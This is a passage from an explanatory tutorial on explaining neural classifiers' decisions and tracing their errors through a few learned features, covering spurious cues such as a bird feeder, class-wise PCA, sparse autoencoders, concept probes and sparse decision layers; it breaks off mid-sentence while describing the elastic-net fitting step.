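# Explaining a classifier's decisions and finding its errors through a few learned features

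## How a classifier turns learned features into a decision

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or online comments into toxic and harmless. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The developers get a program that is usually right, but they don't know why. They can't learn why from a good test score, because a classifier can label test photographs correctly for reasons that will fail elsewhere.

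A classifier network reduces its input to a list of numbers, then weighs them in its last step to reach a decision. One way to explain the decision is to pick out the few numbers that matter most for a class and work out what each one responds to. Analysts also use these numbers to trace mistakes.

### Two parts, one sum

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a deep network as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". The extractor, which contains almost all of the network, takes in pixels or words and computes a list of learned features. Each feature is a number that the network uses in its decision, typically the activation (output value) of one neuron in the next-to-last layer. In a network for animal photographs, one feature might be high when the picture contains feathers and another when it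 contains stripes. The features acquire these roles during training and have no names.

The decision layer is much simpler. For every class it holds one weight per feature, plus a constant called the bias. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up. For an input $x$ and a class $k$,

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\, f_j(x) + b_k$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $k$, $b_k$ is the bias and $D$ is the number of features. The result $z_k$ is the logit of the class. Each product $w_{kj} f_j(x)$ is a contribution, the amount that one feature adds to one class's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit wins.

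Text classifiers have the same structure. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) splits them into a part that extracts features and a part that classifies. The second part is softmax of $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$, which is the formula above for all classes at once.

This approach is attractive because everything hard to follow happens in the extractor. Given the features, the decision is a sum that anyone can check by hand.

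### A bee on a bird feeder

For example, a classifier with four features and two classes might receive a photograph of a bee on a bird feeder. The numbers here are illustrative, the features already have names, and both biases are zero.

| Feature | Value | Hummingbird weight | Hummingbird contribution | Bee weight | Bee contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
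| Feathers | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Feeder | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.40 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Stripes | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.95 |
| Logit | | | 2.80 | | 2.15 |

The hummingbird logit is higher, so the classifier outputs "hummingbird", with a probability of about 66%. This is wrong, and the table shows why: the picture has hardly any beak or feather, and the feeder supplies 2.4 of the 2.8 points.

The feeder raises hummingbird's score over bee's the most, although its weight for hummingbird, 1.2, is smaller than the beak's, 1.5. A feature's effect on the decision depends on its weight, how active it is in this photograph, and how much it adds to the rival class. The feeder puts hummingbird ahead by 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 points, the stripes put bee ahead by 1.95, and the beak and feathers together add 0.4 in hummingbird's favor, so hummingbird wins by 0.65.

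An analyst can also use the sum to work out what would have changed the outcome. If the feeder feature were zero, the logits would be 0.4 and 1.95, and the classifier would correctly output "bee". Any feeder value below about 1.41 would give the same output.

Real classifiers make this mistake. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), trained image classifiers label photographs of bees on feeders as hummingbirds.

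### Why nobody can read a real layer this way

Much of this research relies on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard 2012 version has 1,000 classes. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Its last stage produces 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, and each grid records where some pattern appears in the image. The network averages each grid into a single number, and those 2,048 averages are the learned features.

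The decision layer therefore has 2,048 × 1,000 weights, or just over two million. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the implementation that many researchers use, lists 25,557,032 parameters for the whole network, so this layer holds about 8% of them. Reading its weights at one per second would take more than three weeks without a break, and would not explain what any of the 2,048 features stood for. The text classifiers in *FIND* had 30 features and mostly two classes, so most had only 60 weights in this layer, few enough for a person to look at them all.

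Newer networks make the problem larger. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model that learns from pictures without labels. A linear classifier on top of the frozen model's output reaches 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, which shows that the two-part view still fits current practice. But that output has 4,096 dimensions, so a decision layer for 1,000 classes needs about four million weights.

Looking only at the largest contributions can be misleading in an ordinary decision layer. Such a layer is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights differ from zero, so many small contributions can add up. For example, if the bee photograph had 2,000 further features that each added 0.001 to the bee logit, together they would add 2 points, three times the margin in the table, and reverse the decision. None of them would appear in a list of top features. This is why researchers are interested in sparse decision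 layers, in which most weights are exactly zero and each class depends on few features.

### Core and spurious features

The table contains two sorts of evidence for "hummingbird". A beak is part of the bird, while a feeder is something people hang up to attract it and appears in many of the same photographs. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls an attribute core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it. The same terms can describe the numbers inside a network. A core feature responds to part of the object or meaning that defines the class, and a spurious feature responds to something that often accompanies the class but is not part of it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still uses "core" and "non-core" in this way for a newer type of network.

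Neuhaus and colleagues concede that a proper definition is difficult, and they build theirs in stages. A feeder is merely correlated with hummingbirds if it often appears with them but also appears without them. It becomes spurious once the classifier has learned to treat it as evidence for the class. It becomes harmful if it alone can make the classifier predict hummingbird when none is present. The feeder in the example easily meets this last condition, since a photograph with a feeder value of 2.0 and nothing else would score 2.4 for hummingbird and 0.2 for bee. The stages are useful because relying on context is not always a fault, and people also use surroundings to become more confident about what they are looking at.

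The strength of such cues varies between models. *SpurLens* (2025), which tested models that take both images and text, lists the feeder as a spurious cue for the indigo bunting, a small songbird, in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.6. For a species of cockatoo, the feeder had no measurable effect in Llama 3.2 or GPT-4o-mini.

A core feature can also cause errors. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes "overemphasized" features, such as the buckle on a purse. The buckle is part of the object, but the classifier relies on it so heavily that it tends to miss purses without one.

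Real features are also less clear-cut than "beak" and "feeder". *NeuronTune* (2025) points out that a single neuron generally mixes core and spurious components, usually nonlinearly, so its label describes whichever component dominates.

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. A feature that responds to feeders is spurious for "hummingbird" but would be core for a class called "bird feeder". *NeuronTune* argues that in a well-defined task, a feature that is spurious for one class cannot be core for another. That seems too strong for ImageNet. Wong and colleagues found that people judged a chain-link fence to be a spurious cue for "ballplayer", and ImageNet also has a class for chain-link fences.

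### One decision or a whole class

The table explains a single decision, not how the classifier identifies hummingbirds in general. Researchers call an explanation of one decision local and an explanation of the classifier's general behaviour global.

The same features can describe a whole class or explain a single decision, with different results. To describe a class, Singla and Feizi take the training images that the model assigns to it, average each feature over them, and multiply the average by the class's weight for that feature. Suppose that over all the photographs the illustrative classifier labels "hummingbird", the beak feature averages 1.6, feathers 1.4 and the feeder 0.3. The mean contributions are then 2.4, 1.4 and 0.36. The feeder's is much the smallest because most of these photographs have no feeder in them. A reader who saw only these averages would wrongly think the feeder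 unimportant and would not expect the bee mistake. The bee photograph alone might also mislead, by suggesting that the classifier recognises hummingbirds by their feeders.

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes a bird classifier that represents each species by three features. Its class explanation shows that one feature, which responds to a red eye, normally separates the Bronzed Cowbird from the Shiny Cowbird. In one test photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, the eye is pale and hard to see, and the local explanation shows that this feature is barely active.

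Global explanations have a practical advantage for finding faults. Singla and colleagues note that reviewing many single-image explanations takes a lot of time, and Wong and colleagues add that such explanations can misrepresent the model as a whole. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues likewise note that correcting individual predictions can make a classifier worse overall, so they asked people for feedback on the features instead.

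### Where the approach came from

This approach combines two lines of work. *FIND* (2020) helped people debug text classifiers by showing each learned feature as a word cloud and letting them switch off the irrelevant ones. In the same year, Singla and colleagues studied image errors through the features of an adversarially trained model, which is trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. They used such a model because its features are easier to visualise. In 2021, Wong and colleagues replaced the decision layer itself, using the elastic net, a fitting method that sets many weights to zero. They found that about 20 of the 2,048 features per ImageNet class were enough for nearly the same accuracy. More recent models use as few as five. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) puts a layer of this kind on top of a large frozen image model. Even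 five features can be hard to interpret, because single features in such models still respond to several unrelated things, as Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *MonoQPM* (2026).

### What an analyst does, and how to judge the result

The details differ between studies, but the work usually runs in this order.

1. Choose the units to inspect, most often the neurons of the next-to-last layer.
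2. Cut them down to a few per class, either by fitting a sparse decision layer or by ranking the contributions in the existing one.
3. Look at the inputs that activate each selected feature most strongly, and give the feature a name.
4. Decide whether each named feature is core or spurious for the class.
5. Change a feature, or the input, and check that the decision changes as the explanation predicts.
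6. Trace errors to particular features, then try a repair.

An explanation is good if it is faithful to the classifier, people can understand it, and it helps them fix the classifier's errors.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from persuasiveness, which are easy to confuse. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. This may be the worst case. The decision layer here makes a faithful explanation easier, because the features' contributions add up to the logit. The explanation can still mislead if analysts leave out features or name them badly. For example, if a feature named "feeder" also rises for red flowers, the explanation is wrong even though the contributions are calculated correctly.

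A faithful explanation may still not help its reader. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations whose correctness the researchers controlled. Even when the explanations were fully correct, only some participants did well above chance. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed people how a simulated AI judged the danger to trespassers on railway tracks. People generally did not mind when it relied on the irrelevant background, and sometimes they preferred it. This is a problem for a method that relies on people to notice the feeder. Language models are a doubtful substitute for human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that explanations changed such models' predictions only slightly, so a good score may come from prior knowledge of the task.

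*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a fault must be refutable by experiment, with predictable effects and clear criteria for success. "The feeder feature causes the bee error" qualifies because it predicts that the answer will change when the feature is set to zero, as it does in the example. But the same change can cause a new error. Suppose a blurred photograph of a real hummingbird at a feeder has beak 0.5, feathers 0.4, feeder 2.0 and, because of a striped awning in the background, stripes 1.0. The original classifier correctly chooses hummingbird, by 3.55 to 1.5. With the feeder feature set to zero, it chooses bee, by 1.3 to 1.15.

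## Choosing the units to inspect

Every feature in the bee example had one clear meaning, which made it easy to trace the error to the feeder. Features in real classifiers are messier, so an analyst first has to decide what to count as a feature. The obvious choice is a single neuron. Principal component analysis gives directions, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the classifier's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Those units can also serve as features. The analyst can also name a concept in advance and predict it from the activations.

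### Neurons with several jobs

Neurons are already part of the classifier, and their contributions add up exactly to the logit. Their drawback is that they can be polysemantic, a term for features that respond to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports that neuron 1660 in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower.

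Classes have to share some neurons, because 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes is only about two per class. With the 20 or so features per class that Wong and colleagues needed, the average neuron would have to serve about ten classes. The neurons are also divided unevenly among concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matched neurons in the last layer of a newer version of ResNet-50 to concept labels and counted 146 for dogs, 34 for insects, 32 for food and 31 for birds. ImageNet has nearly 60 kinds of bird, so there are too few bird neurons for each kind to have its own.

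A neuron can support several classes and still have one meaning. One that responds to stripes, for example, might support "zebra", "tiger" and "bee". But Neuhaus and colleagues found that people labelling neurons for Salient ImageNet had marked some as core for one class and spurious for another, even though the images were quite different. An analyst who switches such a neuron off everywhere because it is spurious for one class also removes good evidence for another.

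Estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic vary widely. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic, based on each neuron's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) considered the whole range of activation and found a share of about 85%. *PURE* (2024) sorted the images for each ResNet-50 neuron into two clusters, and the images within a cluster looked much more alike as a result for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) analysed neurons from a late layer of another network, also 2,048 wide, and found at least some polysemanticity in most of them.

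These numbers disagree mostly because they measure different things. The gap between 31% and 85% matters most to an analyst. People name a neuron from the images that activate it most, but an ordinary photograph may activate it only moderately, and the name is much less reliable at that level.

A single neuron can be repaired by splitting it, leaving the rest alone, but someone first has to notice that it needs splitting. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels* splits neuron 1660 into two features. One follows the original neuron on clocks and barely responds to cauliflower, while the other does the reverse. MonoQPM builds such splitting into a classifier that uses very few features per class.

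### Class-wise neural PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Neuhaus and colleagues apply it to one class at a time, using the neurons' contributions to that class rather than their raw activations. A neuron whose weight for the class is near zero therefore has little effect on the components, even if its activation varies a lot.

For an input $x$ and a class $k$, let $c_k(x)$ be the list of all $D$ contributions, so that its $j$-th entry is $w_{kj} f_j(x)$. The logit is then $z_k(x) = \mathbf{1}^\top c_k(x) + b_k$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones that just adds up the entries. Next, average the contributions over the training images of class $k$ to get $\bar c_k$, and compute the class covariance:

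$$C_k = \sum_{i \in \text{class } k} \big(c_k(x_i) - \bar c_k\big)\big(c_k(x_i) - \bar c_k\big)^\top$$

An entry of this matrix is large and positive when two neurons' contributions rise and fall together across the class. If three neurons respond to parts of a feeder, the entries for each pair of them will be large.

The eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_D$ of $C_k$ are the principal directions, in order of how much of the variation each one covers. They have length one and are at right angles to each other, so they can express any deviation from the class average exactly:

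$$c_k(x) - \bar c_k = \sum_{l=1}^{D} v_l \, \big(v_l^\top (c_k(x) - \bar c_k)\big)$$

Adding up the entries on both sides, and putting the average and the bias back, gives the logit again:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{D} \alpha_{kl}(x) + \mathbf{1}^\top \bar c_k + b_k, \qquad \alpha_{kl}(x) = (\mathbf{1}^\top v_l)\,\big(v_l^\top (c_k(x) - \bar c_k)\big)$$

Each $\alpha_{kl}(x)$ is one component's contribution to the logit, and the other two terms are the same for every image. The decomposition is exact because it only regroups the terms of the original sum.

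To illustrate the regrouping, suppose that only two neurons matter for "hummingbird", one responding to red plastic and the other to glass tubes. Suppose also that the class has four training photographs and the bias is zero.

| Photograph | Red plastic contribution | Glass tube contribution | Logit | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
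| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons each contribute 1 on average, so the constant is 2. The first eigenvector gives both neurons equal weight, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and acts as a single "feeder" feature. The second is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the difference between plastic and glass. It accounts for a fifth of the variance but never changes the logit, because its entries sum to zero. The factor $\mathbf{1}^\top v_l$ is therefore worth checking, since a component can vary a lot without affecting the decision.

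Each class gets its own components, so a component's label can't clash between classes the way a neuron's can, but comparing hummingbird with bee means comparing two different sets of components. Anything that appears in every training image of a class becomes part of the constant, so PCA would not find a feeder that was in every hummingbird photograph. The method suits cues that appear in only some of the images, and Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed that the feeder is one. Component 2 captures the feeder where it is visible, in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and component 3 captures another 15% that show part of it, so even in this case one object takes up two components.

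Ranking neurons by their average contribution has the opposite weakness, as the feeder's low average showed earlier. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi had used. The top five neurons for hummingbird showed mostly similar pictures and missed the feeder, while the top five components showed distinct groups of pictures. Across all classes, the components also revealed more spurious features than the neurons when both were held to the same, weaker criterion. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the hummingbird example to present their own method, but the comparison across classes makes cherry-picking a less likely explanation.

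The published totals aren't comparable because Neuhaus and colleagues counted only features that looked harmful. The totals show the opposite pattern, with 630 spurious features from neurons and 322 from components. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose synthesised images made the classifier most confident of the class. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet.

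PCA is less dependable when it ignores the classes and their weights, because the directions with the most variance need not be the most useful for prediction. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) used two to eight of the leading components of an ordinary image network's next-to-last layer to predict properties of galaxies. The components predicted some properties poorly, such as metal content, while a network forced to be sparse during training did well.

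### Training an autoencoder on a news classifier

Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder can return more directions than there are neurons, and the directions don't have to be at right angles. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained one on a language model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, without changing the classifier.

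1. Run articles through the classifier and record the activations at a chosen layer. The classifier splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gives a list of 768 numbers.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild those lists. It has 6,144 hidden units, eight times the number of inputs, and only 8 of them may be active for any one token.
3. Run the articles through again and note which tokens activate each unit.
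4. Read the tokens in their context and decide what the unit responds to.

In symbols, if $a$ is the list of 768 activations, the autoencoder computes

$$h = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training reduces the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat a$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values, here 8, and sets the rest to zero. Each unit has a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The two matrices hold about 9.4 million weights between them, and the training needs no concept labels.

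Several of the resulting units are very specific. One responds to the first number in a sports score, another to the Nintendo Wii and DS, a third to talk of hostages, and a fourth to emotions about finance. But the low activations are noisier here too. A unit whose strongest tokens are all about nuclear weapons responds weakly to international conflict in general, and one for the Space Shuttle responds a little to the verb "shuttled". Five doctoral students who tried the tool liked it, though some doubted the quality of the autoencoders, partly because they couldn't reproduce a unit's behaviour with their own text.

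The link to the decision is looser than for neurons. If the autoencoder reads the very features that enter the decision layer, the logit becomes

$$z_k(x) = \sum_m h_m(x)\,(w_k^\top d_m) + w_k^\top b_{\text{dec}} + b_k + w_k^\top e(x)$$

where $d_m$ is the direction of unit $m$ and $e(x)$ is the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Each unit thus has an effective weight, $w_k^\top d_m$, and a contribution as before. The last term is the part of the score that no unit explains, and an honest account has to report it. When the autoencoder reads single tokens from inside the network, as it can in a language model, even this formula is unavailable because further computation comes in between. Kerrigan and colleagues rank units by how often they accompany particular predictions and errors, and they point out that this shows correlation, not cause.

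Some sparse autoencoders have fewer units than the layer has neurons. *The Deepfake Detective* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) used an eighth as many, with a penalty on the units' absolute values, and drew on only 500 face images. Such a network may summarize the layer usefully, but with fewer units than neurons it is unlikely to separate meanings that share a neuron.

### Are autoencoder units better than neurons?

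The best evidence from vision in favour of sparse autoencoders comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studied CLIP, a model that links images with text. It scores a unit by how similar the images that activate it are to each other. Even when the autoencoder had no more units than the original layer had neurons, about 90% of its units scored better than the neurons. When people were asked which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, they chose the higher-scoring set 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the scores were far apart.

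Using fewer active units made the features cleaner but the reconstruction less accurate. The autoencoder accounted for 66.8% of the variance in the activations with 20 active units, and 31.3% with one. An analyst who explained a classifier through these units would leave out about a third of the variance in the first case and more than two thirds in the second.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared autoencoder units with a simpler baseline, a language model's own neurons. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. That is as compact as an explanation in autoencoder units, and neurons leave no reconstruction error. Explanations using neurons inside a processing block were about 100 times smaller than those using the block's outputs. The researchers suspect this is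 because each inner neuron passes through a nonlinear function on its own, whereas the outputs are mixtures.

The CLIP study compared its autoencoders with the mixed kind of numbers. ResNet-50's features, by contrast, are averages of values that have each passed through a nonlinear function. Neurons may therefore well be a better starting point in ResNet-50 than in the final output of CLIP or a similar transformer. This inference is tentative because the networks are very different, but it would reconcile the two results.

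Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made a more direct comparison, again in language models. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept only the most active neurons for each token. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder units, but over the full range they were clearly harder to interpret, which matches the older results on image classifiers. After a small learned correction, the neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a learned dictionary captures apparently has little effect on what the model does.

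Transcoder units captured fine detail better than neurons did. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder unit contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. If the suspected cue is one particular phrase, there is probably no neuron for it.

Another test is whether the units help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. Some probes used up to 128 autoencoder units and others used the ordinary activations. For each task, the researchers selected the probe that did best on validation data, first without autoencoder probes among the options and then with them. With both kinds available, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14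 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse. Adding autoencoder probes also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

This result is strong for prediction but weaker for explanation. The ordinary probes could use the whole list of activations, which doesn't help someone who wants a handful of readable features. A more worrying result for the analyst is that a unit labelled "living room" did not respond to the French phrase at all. The unit separated the two classes almost perfectly on English text, with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its AUC on French translations was 0.64, so the label was too broad. The units had one clear success, in which a single unit for ungrammatical text did better than an ordinary probe on sentences that were mislabelled in the dataset.

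### Would another run find the same units?

Neurons have the advantage of being fixed once the classifier is trained. An autoencoder is a new network whose units depend on its size, how many units may be active at once, and its initialization.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the units form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they moved units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these units improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder was incomplete. A unit for "make sure", for instance, had no counterpart in an autoencoder half the size. To test whether units could be broken down, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's units. It split a unit for Albert Einstein into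 scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among other things.

The second result arises because the autoencoders are trained to be sparse. Suppose inputs have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six units, one for each colour and shape, can describe every input with two active at a time. Nine units, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the pressure to be sparse favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". For a classifier, this means that a large autoencoder may represent "hummingbird at red feeder" as a single unit, hiding the distinction between core and spurious features that the analyst is looking for. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their breakdown accounts for only 55% of the variance in the larger autoencoder's directions.

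Two runs of the same size can also differ. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared the 50 most important units of one run with those of another and found that on average 47 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 units picked at random. The units an analyst would look at first were therefore the least reproducible. They trace this to a few enormous activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction that each run builds out of different units. Subtracting the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of matching top units from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Checking for the problem first takes almost no effort.

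Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a different fault in TopK autoencoders. When they paraphrased texts, the chance that a rare unit stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of permitted active units rose from 32 to 128. The total number of units made little difference. When more units are allowed to be active, more of them sit just above the cutoff, where a small change in wording can push them below it. Reconstruction improved as the number of active units rose, so tuning for good reconstruction would make the problem worse. A modified training objective recovered about nine percentage points.

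Rare units are important here because a spurious cue may occur in only a small part of the data. But as Huang and colleagues admit, some rare units may respond to wording that a paraphrase properly removes, so losing these units is not always a fault.

Good reconstruction is generally weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. On real activations, autoencoders with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

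*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) trained autoencoders on contributions rather than activations inside a ResNet-50 image classifier, and got nearly identical results from different random starts. However, it compared the runs after summing the units associated with each class, so two runs could agree on those sums even if they divided them differently among the units.

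### Concepts named in advance

The units described so far have to be named after they are found. An analyst who already suspects that the classifier relies on feeders can start with that concept, usually by collecting photographs with and without feeders and training a probe on the classifier's features to distinguish them. The probe's weights give a direction $u$ for "feeder". In the layer before the decision layer, moving the features a distance $t$ along $u$ changes the logit of class $k$ by exactly $t\, w_k^\top u$, so the sign of $w_k^\top u$ shows whether the concept supports the class. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known method of this kind. Other methods make the whole decision pass through named concepts.

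This method works only for concepts that somebody thought to collect examples of. Nobody would have collected pictures of cauliflower to explain a neuron for clocks, for instance. The examples also have to be labeled correctly, and often they aren't. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the result of the vote differed from 25% of the labels.

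A probe can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text tended to end in a full stop and the human text in a space, and the ordinary probe responded mostly to punctuation. The probe made the same kind of error it was meant to find in the classifier, such as relying on a feeder to identify a hummingbird.

Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the network has a feature for the concept. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test of two-word phrases, single neurons predicted the phrases with an average AUC of 0.988, although the neurons' strongest activations almost never fell on those phrases. A network may also carry information that its decision hardly uses. The product $w_k^\top u$ helps show whether the decision uses the information, but its usefulness depends on how well $u$ represents the concept.

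### Matching the unit to the job

| Unit | Suits | Data | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Exact accounts of single decisions, especially in networks like ResNet-50 | Inputs covering weak as well as strong activations | No training; some neurons need splitting |
| Class-wise components | Finding cues that appear in part of a class | Training images with class labels | Little computing; a short look at each class |
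| Autoencoder units | Open-ended searches and very specific patterns, especially in transformers | Many unlabelled activations | Training, repeat runs and thousands of units to sift |
| Named concepts | Checking a definite suspicion | Examples with and without the concept | Collecting and checking the examples |

For an image classifier with a few thousand features, class-wise components look like the best first tool for finding spurious cues. They take little compute, preserve the logit, and have outperformed single neurons on the same network. They may miss a cue that all of a class's images share, so it makes sense to also inspect the neurons with the highest average contributions.

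An autoencoder is easier to justify when the classifier is a transformer, or when the cue might be as narrow as a single phrase. It also takes the most computation. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor to train each autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text, and an analyst should train at least two to see which units recur. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025) suggests that the number of features also matters. In a network that classifies galaxies by shape, the top five principal components matched the astronomers' categories better than the top five autoencoder units did. When the top 64 of each were compared, the autoencoder units matched better, and some of them detected features that the categories omit, such as dust lanes in edge-on galaxies.

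The units also work well in sequence. An analyst could use class-wise components to find the feeder, then train a probe for "feeder" on the highest-scoring images. Running the probe on the other bird classes would show where else the feeder counts as evidence.

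## Fitting a sparse linear layer on fixed features

An analyst who chooses neurons as the units still has about 2,000 of them for each class. Wong and colleagues shorten the list by fitting a sparse decision layer in five steps.

1. Freeze the network, run all the training examples through it once, and store the features.
2. Standardise each feature, so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training data.
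3. Set aside a tenth of the training examples for validation.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the other examples with the elastic net, which adds a penalty for non-zero weights. Start with a penalty so high that every weight is zero, then lower it in about 100 stages. The resulting series of classifiers is the regularisation path.
5. Measure the accuracy of each classifier on the validation examples and keep one.

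The features stay fixed because the aim is to understand an existing network. Other methods, such as *Take 5* (2023), then fine-tune the features for the sparse layer. The sparse layer is a different classifier from the original, so an analyst has to check separately how well it explains the original's decisions.

Step 2 standardises the features because the penalty depends on the size of the weights, and a weight depends on the units of its feature. If the feeder feature ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 2, a weight a tenth as large would give the same contribution with a smaller penalty, so the fit would favour the feeder only because of its units. After standardising, a feature is zero when it is at its average, not when it is absent, so a photograph without a feeder gets a small negative contribution to "hummingbird". To return to the original units, the analyst divides each weight by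 the feature's standard deviation and adjusts the bias.

### The two penalties

Writing $\tilde f(x)$ for the standardised features, the fit looks for the weights $W$ and biases $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(W\tilde f(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k,j}\Big[\alpha\,|w_{kj}| + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w_{kj}^2\Big]$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, and $y_i is the correct class of example $i$. The loss $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, which is low when the correct class gets a high probability. $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides it between the absolute values and the squares of the weights. The penalty does not apply to the biases.

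Only the absolute-value penalty produces weights of exactly zero. Shrinking a weight from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers its absolute value by 0.1 and half its square by 0.095. Shrinking it from 0.1 to zero also lowers the absolute value by 0.1, but it lowers half the square by only 0.005. With the squared penalty alone, removing a small weight barely lowers the penalty, so nearly every weight stays nonzero. Fitting with only the squared penalty is called ridge regression, and fitting with only the absolute-value penalty is called the lasso.

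Wong, Santurkar and Mądry note in *glm saga*, their software's documentation, that $\alpha$ is typically 0.8 or 0.99. The code they released as *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers* (2021) uses 0.99 by default, so in practice their elastic net is close to a lasso.

### How a weight becomes exactly zero

The fitting program alternates between two moves. It shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss, then applies the penalties to each weight separately. For a weight $\beta$, the second move is

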